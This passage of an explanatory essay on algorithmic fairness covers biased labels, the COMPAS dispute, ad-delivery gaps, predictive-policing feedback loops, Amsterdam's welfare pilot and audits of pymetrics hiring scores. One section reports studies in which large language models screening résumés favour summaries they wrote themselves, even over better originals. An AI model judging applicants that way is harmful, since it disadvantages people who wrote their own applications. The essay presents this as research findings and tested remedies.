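Careless errors can distort what a model learns even when no prejudice is involved, according to research that *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reviews. If clerks record one outcome in ten the wrong way round, a group with a true default rate of 50% will still have a recorded rate of 50%, because the errors cancel out. A group with a true rate of 20% will have a recorded rate of 26%, so it will look riskier than it is, even though the clerks made errors at the same rate for both groups.

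*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) shows how the bias a model learns from its labels depends on proxies. It analyses a setting in which reviewers rate men too high and women too low by the same amount. The bias this adds to the model is the difference between those two errors, multiplied by how well the application reveals gender, so the model adds no bias if nothing in the application indicates gender. If reviewers favour men by one point overall, and an application looks 90% likely to be from a man when written as a man's but 10% likely when written as a woman's, the model adds 0.8 of a point of bias.

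Lending simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) fit this result. When the recorded outcomes were biased but no other input depended on the protected attribute, leaving that attribute out of the model corrected the bias. The other fairness constraints all failed because they relied on the biased outcomes. Removing race can therefore correct for biased labels, but only when no other input is a proxy for race, and real application forms usually contain many proxies.

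The inputs can be biased even if the labels are correct. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) gives the example of measuring job stability by days worked in the past three years, which counts against women who took maternity leave. A designer could spot this by considering each input in turn. Exposing biased labels usually requires a second source of information, such as sales figures to compare with managers' ratings, or new reviewers who rate a sample of old files with the names removed. The IRS had such a source in its random audits, but many employers have nothing similar.

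### COMPAS and the conflict between measures

ProPublica's main finding about COMPAS concerned race, and it started a dispute in which both sides had their figures roughly right. The journalists obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matched them with criminal records. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. The journalists counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Their results for black and white defendants were:

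| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Flagged, among those who reoffended (hit rate) | 1,369 of 1,901 (72%) | 505 of 966 (52%) |
| Reoffended, among those flagged (precision) | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

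ProPublica emphasised the false positive rates. A black defendant who did not reoffend was nearly twice as likely as a white one to have been flagged. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion of racial bias and argued that the scores had predictive parity, meaning that precision, the share of flagged defendants who reoffended, was much the same for each race. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports an important error in how ProPublica assembled its data, so the exact numbers need some caution, but the conflict between the two measures doesn't depend on them.

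Suppose 50% of people reoffend in one group of 1,000 and 20% in another, and a score has a precision and a hit rate of 60% in both. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the score flags 300 of them. Since those 300 are 60% of everyone flagged, it flags 500 people in total, including 200 of the 500 who don't reoffend, so the false positive rate is 40%. In the second group, 200 people reoffend and the score flags 120 of them. It flags 200 people in total, including 80 of the 800 who don't reoffend, so the false positive rate is 10%.

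The same steps work for any group. If $r$ is the share who reoffend, $h$ is the hit rate and $v$ is the precision, then

$$\text{false positive rate} = h \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times \frac{r}{1-r}$$

The last fraction is 1 for the first group and 0.25 for the second. If the hit rate and precision are equal across the groups, the first group's false positive rate must therefore be four times as high, however carefully anyone designs the score. A developer could make precision and false positive rates equal instead, but the hit rates would then differ. For example, both groups would have a false positive rate of about 13% if the score flagged 20% of reoffenders in the first group and 80% in the second. The conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the score never flags anyone wrongly (or never flags a reoffender, which would make it useless).

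By the same formula, if COMPAS had achieved its overall precision of 61% and hit rate of 63% for both races, the false positive rates would still have been about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The difference in recorded reoffending therefore made roughly three quarters of ProPublica's 21-point gap unavoidable in this sense. Most of the rest arose because COMPAS flagged a larger share of black reoffenders than of white ones.

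This doesn't show that COMPAS is fair, because an arrest is not the same as an offence. Zuiderveen Borgesius cites research showing that police records over-represent the ethnic groups and neighbourhoods that police concentrate on. Part of the difference between 51% and 39% may therefore come from bias in the arrest data. ProPublica's and Northpointe's measures can't detect this bias because both use arrests to determine who reoffended.

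Researchers published general proofs of the conflict only from 2016 onwards, but nobody needed a proof to draw up the table. Larson and colleagues took their method from a 2006 study of a different risk score. That score had wrongly classified 42.7% of African American men as high risk, compared with 27.7% of white men. By 2013, according to a review they cite, most risk tools had undergone only one or two validation studies in the United States, often by the tools' own developers. One of the reviewers found no substantial set of studies on racial bias. Before using the score, Northpointe or a court could have compared error rates on past defendants and then decided in public which kind of error mattered more.

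Lenders have a harder task because they see outcomes for only some people, which is known as the selective labels problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops methods for estimating the trade-off between accuracy and fairness in this situation. Coston would rather avoid arguing over fairness measures and ask first whether the model predicts the right thing. That seems the right order, but the measures will still conflict for a model with a good target if the groups' true rates differ.

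### What designers could know without measuring

Designers could have foreseen all five kinds of problem by 2016, though some are harder to foresee without measurement than others. The conflict between fairness measures requires the least measurement. A designer who knows that two groups reoffend or default at different rates can work out by simple arithmetic, before anyone trains a model, that some measure will be unequal between them.

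Designers can often tell from general knowledge which group a proxy or target is likely to disadvantage. Evolv knew about segregated housing, and the makers of the health-care software could have known about unequal spending. But only measurement could show how many sick patients the software was passing over, or that one rare value of an input identifies a minority.

Designers who use unrepresentative data or biased labels can foresee a risk of unfairness, but often not whom it will harm. Measuring accuracy separately for each group will usually reveal a group that the model fits badly. Biased labels can go undetected even then, because the check relies on the same labels. A designer with no independent measure of performance has the best claim that a particular bias was unforeseeable, but should have known that the model's apparent accuracy didn't show it was fair.

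## Could designers foresee unfairness that arises in use?

A model with a sound target, representative data and accurate labels can still become unfair after its designers have finished it. In their 1996 article *Bias in Computer Systems*, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted bias by its origin. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the people who build a system, like the staff's prejudices at St George's. Technical bias comes from the design itself. For example, a flight-booking system that can show only a few flights on each screen favours the airlines its ranking puts on the first screen. Emergent bias appears only when people use the finished system. Friedman and Nissenbaum imagined, for example, a cash machine with written instructions in a neighbourhood where most people can't read.

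Designers seem to have their best excuse when bias is emergent, since it then depends on people and events outside their control. The excuse is weak in the cash machine case, because anyone who knew the neighbourhood could have predicted the problem. It is stronger when the unfairness depends on what strangers do.

### Advertising prices

An advert can reach more men than women even if neither the advertiser nor the software favours men. For *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2017) placed a social media advert for careers in science, technology, engineering and maths in 191 countries, and set it to reach men and women alike. Men saw it about 2.53 million times and women about 1.98 million times, a difference of 28%. Among people aged 35 to 44, the difference was 45%.

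The two economists looked for the cause by elimination. In every age group, women who saw the advert clicked on it more often than men did, so the software wasn't reacting to a lack of interest. The gap also showed no clear link to women's education or employment in each country, so the software probably hadn't learned local prejudice. The remaining explanation was price. An auction decides which advert fills each space, and the platform's suggested bids were about 5 cents higher for women on average, a large difference given that a click on the careers advert cost about 9 cents. Separate sales data showed that young women who clicked on adverts were especially likely to buy something, which gave other advertisers a reason to pay more for them.

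In the published version of the study, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) call this crowding out. Suppose other advertisers outbid an employer for 30% of the spaces shown to men and 45% of those shown to women. The employer bids the same for everyone but wins 70% of the men's spaces and 55% of the women's, so its rate for women is 0.79 times its rate for men.

A later experiment on Facebook supports this explanation, which was reached by elimination and so could have missed a cause nobody considered. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) ran identical adverts for the same audience with different budgets. Men made up over 55% of the people who saw the advert when the budget was very low, and under 45% when it was high.

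Ali and colleagues also found a cause unrelated to price. Facebook tries to predict which adverts people will find relevant, and its predictions followed stereotypes. An advert about bodybuilding could reach an audience over 80% male, and one about cosmetics an audience over 90% female, although the team had requested the same audience for both. The team then made the pictures more than 98% transparent, so people saw only a white square. Delivery still differed, which suggests that software classified the pictures before any viewer had reacted to them.

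Real job adverts produced similar gaps. Adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier adverts and 75% black for taxi company adverts. These figures describe only the adverts the team placed, but an employer who chose the same settings would have had no reason to expect such results.

An employer could hardly have predicted the size of these gaps, which depend on other companies' bids and Facebook's private predictions. Advertisers can easily notice a gap between men and women afterwards, because Facebook tells them how many of each saw an advert. Facebook doesn't report race, so Ali and colleagues had to devise their own way of measuring racial gaps.

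Lambrecht and Tucker suggest running separate campaigns for men and women and paying more for the women's. However, Facebook agreed in a legal settlement to stop advertisers from targeting job, housing and credit adverts by sex. The ban prevents deliberate exclusion, but it also seems to rule out separate campaigns, the simplest correction.

### Feedback loops

A system can also create the data that appear to confirm its predictions. Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, and one patrol in ten leads to an arrest in either district. Police used to patrol A more often, so the records show 60 arrests in A and 40 in B. The department now sends 100 patrols a week, divided in proportion to past arrests, so each week 60 patrols make 6 arrests in A and 40 patrols make 4 in B. After ten weeks the totals are 120 and 80, and A still appears to have 60% of the crime. If the department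 instead sends every patrol to the district with more recorded arrests, the totals after ten weeks are 160 and 40, and A appears to have 80% of the crime.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that even a slight real difference can lead to an extreme result. Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, and the department sends each patrol at random, in proportion to past records. If $x$ is B's share of those records, the chance that the next recorded crime comes from B is

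$$\frac{0.11x}{0.11x + 0.10(1-x)}$$

When $x$ is 50%, the chance is 52.4%, which is the correct share. But once B's share reaches 52.4%, the chance rises to 54.8%, because B now has both more patrols and more crime per patrol. The chance is always higher than the current share, so B's share keeps rising toward 100%.

The outcome in the proof can take a long time to emerge. With rates this close and equal records at the start, A's total would have to grow about a thousandfold before B had twice as many recorded crimes as A. A larger difference in crime rates would speed this up, as would a rule that always favours the district with the highest forecast.

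Residents' crime reports reach the records whether or not police are nearby, so they weaken the loop, but they don't remove it. Suppose B has twice as much crime as A, and the system gives equal weight to residents' reports and officers' discoveries. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, B ends up with about 73% of the patrols, although it has 67% of the crime.

The best-known test of a real product is a simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, which Ensign and colleagues describe. Lum and Isaac applied PredPol, a system that several US police forces used, to drug crime in Oakland, and used public health data to estimate where drug users lived. PredPol's forecasts moved far from those estimates and kept sending police back to the same places. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) notes that these neighbourhoods were predominantly black. It describes a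 similar loop in hiring, where the people a biased tool selects become training examples for its next version.

Designers could have foreseen this problem without any data, because the proof depends only on the rule for assigning patrols. Monitoring is less useful here than for adverts, because a department that checks forecasts against arrests will find that police do make arrests where the software sends them. The department needs evidence that doesn't depend on the forecasts, such as arrests from a few patrols sent to places chosen at random, much as the IRS audits some taxpayers at random. It should also divide arrests by visits. In the example with equal crime, 6 arrests in 60 visits is the same rate as 4 in 40.

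### Combining fair components

An employer can test two stages of hiring, find no gap at either and still select women half as often as men:

| | Pass the first test | Pass the second test | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 women | 50 | 50 | 25 |

This happens if the men who pass one test are the same men who pass the other, while the women's results on the two tests are unrelated. For instance, long experience and recent experience might go together in men's careers, but not in the careers of women who have taken time out. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) shows more generally that classifiers that are fair in isolation don't necessarily form a fair system, and that careful designers can build a fair system from components that seem unfair. Testing each component separately can therefore make a system seem more or less fair than it is.

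Small gaps can also compound across stages. If women pass each of seven stages at 96% of the men's rate, every stage satisfies the four-fifths rule. But the ratio for the whole process is 0.96 to the seventh power, or about 0.75, which fails the rule.

An employer can find either problem by comparing the people who enter the process with those who reach the end, if it has the records. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits a seven-stage process at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency that searches for candidates with another company's software. The agency keeps no record of which candidates the search leaves out, so it can't tell whether the search leaves out one group more often. It also doesn't systematically track what happens to candidates after it sends an employer a shortlist. Combined effects of this kind are easy to anticipate in principle, but the agency couldn't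 have measured them across the whole process.

### Amsterdam's welfare check

A fair model can become unfair when the population it is used on changes, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of honest welfare applicants with one address on file and 30% of those with several. If a quarter of Dutch applicants and a quarter of foreign applicants have several addresses, the model wrongly flags 15% of each group. If the share among foreign applicants later rises to half, the model will wrongly flag 20% of them but still 15% of Dutch applicants.

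Amsterdam learned how unstable a fairness result can be when it tried to build a fair system for checking welfare applications. The Netherlands had reason to be cautious, because authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud in a scandal that involved an algorithm. The government resigned over it in 2021. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city began designing the system, called Smart Check, in 2019. The software would replace caseworkers in deciding which applications to send to investigators. Investigators can demand bank records or visit an applicant's home, and in more than half of cases they find nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more real errors.

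The city took most of the precautions that experts recommend. It chose a model that people can read, trained it on 3,400 past investigations and limited it to 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. It excluded sex, nationality and age, and tried to exclude proxies such as postcodes. The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. A council representing welfare recipients persuaded the city to drop some inputs but still opposed the project, arguing in March 2022 that checking everyone this way was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

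Before its welfare fraud model affected anyone, Amsterdam ran it on the previous year's applications and had investigators recheck the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the city measured the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, which was 17.7% for applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% for Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The caseworkers' decisions were also biased, but against women and Dutch citizens.

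The team tried to correct the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. It gave justified investigations less weight if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more weight if the applicant had a Western one. It did the opposite for unjustified investigations. The retrained model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, said that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. But the city had not checked whether the model treated applicants with and without children equally. Lighthouse Reports did, and found that the correction had widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

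In 2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 new applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications with real errors. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch citizens more often than other applicants.

Lighthouse Reports convincingly attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was probably too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but nobody has explained why the bias reversed. The new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that affected the model's output.

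The gap could also be due to chance. Suppose half the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of men and 18.3% of women, a rate 22% higher. A two-sample test would give a z of about 1.8, just short of the usual 1.96 threshold for statistical significance. Testing a gap that size reliably would take about 4,000 applications. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted roughly another 12 months of testing, which would have supplied enough applications at the pilot's pace.

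The city stopped the pilot in November 2023. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible, said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. De Koning said the team could not be certain that the model didn't discriminate. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says officials abandoned the project in autumn 2024.

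The decision was reasonable, since more testing would have exposed more people to needless investigations prompted by a model with no proven benefit. However, it returned the work to caseworkers whose decisions had shown much the same bias as the pilot. The city promised a report on their biases, then postponed it several times.

### Screening software that favours its own writing

Applicants can also change the conditions in which a system works. Many now write applications with large language models, and many employers use the same kind of model to screen those applications. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether a model favors text it generated. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common and had each model write a new opening summary from the rest of the résumé. The model then chose between the original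 summary and its own.

After adjusting for differences in writing quality, the team found that the larger models favoured their own summaries by 67 to 82 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the 82-point gap, which means it chose its own version about 91 times in 100. Models did this even when human judges thought the original was better. The results were mixed when models compared their own text with another model's, and GPT-4o preferred summaries by the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 to its own.

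In a simulated shortlist, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be selected than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own summaries. Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to tell the model to ignore who wrote a summary, and the other was to let it vote alongside two much smaller models. The table gives the remaining preference in percentage points:

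| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82 | 79 | 72 |
| Instruction to ignore the source | 61 | 30 | 60 |
| Vote with two small models | 30 | 23 | 29 |

The vote looks much more effective, but the small models may be poor at identifying good applications. An employer would need to check this, because choosing at random would also avoid favouring a model's own writing.

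The effect is much smaller when every applicant uses a language model. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 newer models write cover letters for 500 candidate-job pairs, and had nine of those models score the letters. When the screening model also saw the candidate's CV, the strongest preference any model showed for its own letters was 0.22 points on a ten-point scale, and one model showed essentially none. The models mostly agreed on which letters were better. They gave higher scores to letters that closely matched the job advert and were easy to read, and lower scores to letters by two small models that can run on a laptop.

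The team tested whether such differences could change who gets an interview by giving the stronger half of the candidates letters written by one model and the weaker half letters written by another. In the worst combination of models, an average of 1.8 of the 25 strong candidates for a job lost their places because of the choice of model. Random variation in the scores displaced about two more.

Pagan and colleagues worry that this will hurt poorer applicants, who they assume must use the small models. That assumption is doubtful because several companies offer better chatbots for free. The 2025 results suggest that people who write their own applications have more to lose.

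Employers who bought screening software before applicants used language models couldn't have found the problem in their own records. But by 2023, researchers had reported that language models tend to favour their own answers when they act as judges, so later buyers had some warning. An employer can test for the effect before launch by having several models rewrite the same applications and comparing the scores.

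### What pilots and monitoring can detect

In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the fairness researcher Hilde Weerts says that people can only really determine discrimination once it has occurred. Amsterdam's first trial seems to be a partial exception, because it used real applications and revealed a large bias without subjecting anyone to an investigation. If the city had repeated the trial on new applications after correcting the model, it might well have discovered before the live pilot that the bias had reversed. But such a trial can't reveal some problems, such as feedback loops, because its predictions don't affect what anyone does next.

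A good result can also go out of date. At Barcelona Activa, the gap between men's and women's chances of being shortlisted fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so the conclusion of a single audit would have depended on the year. Galdón-Clavell argues for continuous monitoring. That advice could benefit Galdón-Clavell's own auditing firm, but these figures support it.

Regular monitoring still misses whatever the records leave out. Pagan and colleagues point out that employers don't know which writing tool each applicant used, so selection rates by race and sex can look normal while the screening software favours certain tools. Employers can detect this with experiments on matched applications, but only if they suspect it.

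Designers could therefore have foreseen most of the unfairness in these cases through a calculation or a trial before launch. The gaps in advertising are harder to predict because they depend on auctions that nobody can run in advance, but an advertiser can check the results for men and women soon after launch. Early detection helps only if someone acts on it. Amsterdam stopped its pilot within months, but St George's was still using its admissions program two years after William Evans had raised concerns.

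## How a system can pass an overall bias test and fail within groups

An employer or vendor that monitors its software regularly can still miss a large gap if it adds together decisions that it should keep apart. Suppose a vendor screens applicants for warehouse jobs and finance jobs:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.71 |
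| Finance jobs | 70 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.64 |
| Both together | 120 of 200 (60%) | 115 of 200 (57.5%) | 0.96 |

The selection rates for both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, and gaps this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (z = 2.9 for the warehouse jobs and 3.6 for the finance jobs). But the gaps run in opposite directions, so they nearly cancel out and the combined ratio passes easily, even though members of group A are still at a disadvantage when they apply for warehouse jobs.

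Pooling can also hide a gap by diluting it. Suppose a system selects 60 of 100 applicants from each group for each of nine positions. For a tenth, it selects 60 of 100 from group B but only 30 of 100 from group A. The combined rates are 57% for A and 60% for B, a ratio of 0.95. No position favors group A to offset its low selection rate for the tenth.

An auditor can keep gaps in opposite directions from cancelling out by squaring each job's z-score and adding the squares. For the warehouse and finance jobs, the total is 21. If neither job had a real gap, the total would exceed 6 only about one time in twenty.

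### How pymetrics tried to remove bias

The best-documented real case is pymetrics, a vendor that scored job applicants on how they played online games. Its researchers pooled results from many jobs and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under the four-fifths rule.

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, details the serious effort the company had also made to prevent such gaps. In the version they examined, the games produced 64 measurements of each player. A data scientist used these to train a model for each client, without giving it anyone's race or sex, and then tested it on a separate "bias group". This was typically more than 10,000 earlier players who had stated their race and sex, with each group equally represented. If any group's selection rate was less than four-fifths of the highest, the data scientist looked for another combination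 of measurements that still predicted well but had a smaller gap. If no combination passed, pymetrics said, it didn't release a model.

In 2020 pymetrics paid for researchers at Northeastern University to audit this process. It gave the university the money as a grant, in advance, so that payment couldn't depend on the result, and the auditors kept the right to publish. Four of the resulting paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, but Wilson and colleagues say those four did not alter the audit's methods or results.

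The auditors read the code behind seven models that pymetrics had built for clients, and had the full data for one of them. They tried to trick the system into accepting a biased model by feeding it distorted data about current employees, and failed every time. They also found that a second data scientist had to review each model and a checklist of over 100 questions before the model's release. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit.

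That verdict seems right for the question they had agreed to examine, whether pymetrics tested its models as it claimed. But the people in the bias group were not the people who would apply for a particular job. Suppose a model selects cautious players, and half of the black players and half of the white players in the bias group are cautious. The model passes with a ratio of 1. If 70% of the white applicants and 50% of the black applicants for a particular job are cautious, the ratio for that job is 0.71.

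The auditors warned that the test could be flawed if the bias group didn't represent real applicants. They were somewhat reassured by the company's statement that it retested models every year on actual applicants, but they had agreed not to audit those retests.

They also found that members of different racial groups often played the games differently. After allowing for the number of tests, 17.5% of their comparisons between pairs of racial groups showed a significant difference on some measurement. So by 2020 pymetrics had evidence that its games carried some information about race.

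### Four million applications, one position at a time

Bommasani and colleagues obtained the company's records of 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, made between December 2018 and December 2022. Their analysis of the pooled records agreed with pymetrics. The selection rates were 52.5% for black applicants and 58.3% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

They then tested each position separately, as the US guidelines do, leaving out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. The last column of the table covers only positions that still showed adverse impact after a correction for the number of tests:

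| | Overall selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact | Adverse impact after correction | Group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.74% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.87% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.82% |

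The correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, is needed because hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms. It ranks the results from most to least surprising, sets the strictest standard for the first, and loosens it for each one after. With 772 tests, the most surprising result counts only if chance would produce it less than about once in 15,000 tries. For the tenth, the threshold is about once in 1,500. On average, no more than about 5% of the results that pass should be false alarms. The uncorrected figures still matter because a regulator investigating one employer would not correct for hundreds of other employers' jobs.

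Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to the 82 positions, and 30.7% of black applicants applied to at least one of them. Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) reports that 26% of black applicants were affected, but 26% is the share of their applications that went to these positions. If these positions had selected everyone at the rate of their most successful group, another 11,513 applications from black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have received a recommendation.

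The 82 positions made up about a tenth of positions but received a quarter of black people's applications because they were unusually large. They averaged nearly 490 applications from black people, compared with at most about 170 for the other positions tested. Large positions are overrepresented among the 82 partly because small ones have too few applicants to confirm even a large gap, so some small positions with serious gaps probably went undetected.

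Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the study's authors, explains the difference between the pooled and separate results with an imaginary tool that favours black applicants for warehouse jobs and white applicants for finance jobs. The study's results look more like dilution. If large gaps had mostly cancelled out, many positions should have shown adverse impact against white applicants, but only four did. Smaller gaps in favour of black applicants may have offset some of the gaps against them. The distinction matters because gaps that cancel leave neither group with fewer recommendations overall, but black applicants in the study did worse overall and much worse in certain jobs.

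Pooling even similar jobs hid the problem. For computing and mathematical jobs, the overall impact ratio for black applicants was 0.81, which narrowly passes. Yet 15 of the 48 positions tested had adverse impact against them, or 8 after the correction. Auditors have to test each position separately to find this, although guidance on New York City's audit law appears to call for combining data from many employers.

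### How far the results reach

Most applicants had no recorded race, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect that they undercounted the people affected. They are probably right about the totals, but the missing data could distort the ratios in either direction. For example, if successful black applicants were less willing than other applicants to state their race, the measured gap would be too large.

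The study sorted applicants only into recommended and not recommended, although some clients divided them into three or five tiers. The gap among people in the top tier could therefore be larger or smaller than the one in the table. The team didn't know whom the employers interviewed or hired, and had no independent evidence of how well the scores predicted performance at work. An employer might be able to justify some of the gaps, or an equally good model might have had smaller ones.

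The four-fifths rule is a US standard, but many of the applicants were not American. Only 16% gave the United States as their country, though more than half gave no country, and the most common city in the data was London. The figures are a reasonable measure of how unequal the recommendations were, but not a count of possible violations of US law.

The records end in 2022, the year another company acquired pymetrics, so they may not describe the current product. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026), and it does not appear to have answered the findings publicly since.

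### Rejection by every employer

Selection rates also can't show whether several employers are rejecting the same people. Suppose two employers each reject 40% of every group. If their decisions are unrelated, 16% of the people who apply to both will be rejected by both. If they use the same model, 40% will. An audit that compares selection rates between groups would get the same result in both cases.

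At pymetrics, 42 models served more than one company. The vendor also reused each person's game results for 330 days, so someone who applied to two companies with the same model received the same score twice. Few applicants applied to companies that shared a model, but different models often agreed too. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of the people who made four applications were turned down for all four. If the decisions were unrelated, only about 3% would be, given the average rejection rate of 41.8%. Of the 522 people who made ten applications, 4%, or about 20 people, received no recommendations. If the decisions were unrelated, this would happen to about one person in 6,000.

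The team made a more careful comparison, using the actual rejection rates of the positions people applied to. Repeated rejection was still more common than chance would produce, however many applications people submitted.

However, chance is an imperfect standard, because good employers acting independently would also tend to reject the same weak applicants, and the team had no separate measure of how suitable anyone was. To show that employers normally behave differently, the team examined an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Repeated rejection was close to the rate expected by chance. But the researchers had tried to make the invented applicants equally appealing, so there were few weak applicants for the companies to reject in common. The comparison therefore can't separate the effects of shared software and sound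 judgment.

People who find a job tend to stop applying, so those who make many applications may include an unusually high number whom employers keep rejecting. To avoid this problem, the team ran a simulation, asking pymetrics to score 1,000 randomly chosen applicants for jobs they had never applied to. The company produced usable results for 939 people and 495 models. The least successful person passed 52 of the models.

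The team then limited each person to models for jobs sought by people who had applied to some of the same jobs. An applicant had to apply to 25 of these to bring the risk of rejection from all of them below one in a thousand. If the decisions had been unrelated, 10 would have been enough. So pymetrics had no universal blacklist, but someone who made four or five applications had fewer separate chances than the number of applications suggested.

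### Groups within groups

A single job can also conceal gaps if an auditor checks one characteristic at a time:

| | Younger applicants selected | Older applicants selected |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Women | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

An employer selects 60% each of men, women, younger people and older people, so separate tests for sex and age find no bias. Yet it selects older men and younger women half as often as younger men and older women.

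The results for pymetrics also look worse when race and sex are combined. When applicants were grouped by sex alone, only 0.6% of women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against women. But 44% of black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against black women, and 35% of black men's went to positions with adverse impact against black men. Both figures are well above the 26% for black applicants as a whole. Some of the increase comes from the method, because the most successful of eight groups usually has a higher selection rate than the most successful of four, which lowers the ratio of every other group's rate to the top rate.

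The 2020 auditors had agreed not to test combinations of groups. Wilson and colleagues report that pymetrics was interested in exploring them. But US regulators didn't require such tests, and the company might have faced a legal dispute if it had chosen a less accurate model to meet its own standard.

Race and sex produce only a few combinations, but the number rises very quickly as an auditor adds characteristics. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, an auditor can define a group by requiring a yes, requiring a no or ignoring each one. That allows

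$$3^{10} - 1 = 59{,}048$$

different groups. With 20 characteristics there are about 3.5 billion.

The computer scientist Michael Kearns and his co-authors proved in 2018 that finding a badly treated group is computationally hard in the worst case. They showed that the task is equivalent to a known problem in machine learning, which is roughly that of finding simple rules that predict the model's decisions. Suppose a model selects 60% of all applicants but only 30% of older black women. A guess that the model will select everyone is right 60% of the time, and adding a rule that predicts rejection for older black women makes it more accurate. Computer scientists have strong reasons to think that no program can always find such rules quickly, even if the rules only join characteristics with "and".

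Ordinary learning programs still often find badly treated groups in practice, and Kearns and his co-authors used them for this purpose. But if such a program finds no badly treated group, the auditor can't be sure that none exists.

A single employer testing for bias within small groups will usually run short of applicants before it runs short of computing power. Suppose 10% of applicants are black, half are women, 15% are over 50 and 10% have a disability, and these characteristics are unrelated. A position with 2,404 applicants, the pymetrics average, would then have about two disabled black women over 50, too few for any test to detect a pattern. The vendor could find about 3,000 applications from such women among its four million, but only by pooling positions, which can hide the gaps the auditor is looking for.

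Auditors can get around this shortage by submitting invented or stored applications. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) presents a method for doing so with as few queries as possible. One existing approach is to query a model until the auditor can build a copy, then measure the copy's bias. This reveals far more than the auditor needs, and someone could use the copy to steal the product. Another is to estimate each group's selection rate from a large sample. Detecting a five-point gap takes about 1,560 people per group, so 80 groups would require roughly 125,000 people.

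In Ajarra and Basu's method, the auditor instead learns only how the model's treatment of the groups differs, choosing each new query based on the earlier answers. The method estimates the largest gap between any two groups, identifies which group the model favours and shows for what kinds of applicants the gap is widest. Another version works when the model owner falsifies some answers to hide unfairness, as long as each answer is more likely to be true than false.

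Their method can audit many groups with fewer resources and is harder to cheat, but it doesn't solve the problem that Kearns and his co-authors identified. The auditor has to supply a list of separate groups at the start. If the list contains only racial groups, the method might show that a racial gap is widest among older applicants, but it won't search every combination of race, age, sex and disability for gaps affecting groups that nobody listed.

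### Reading the code and reading the records

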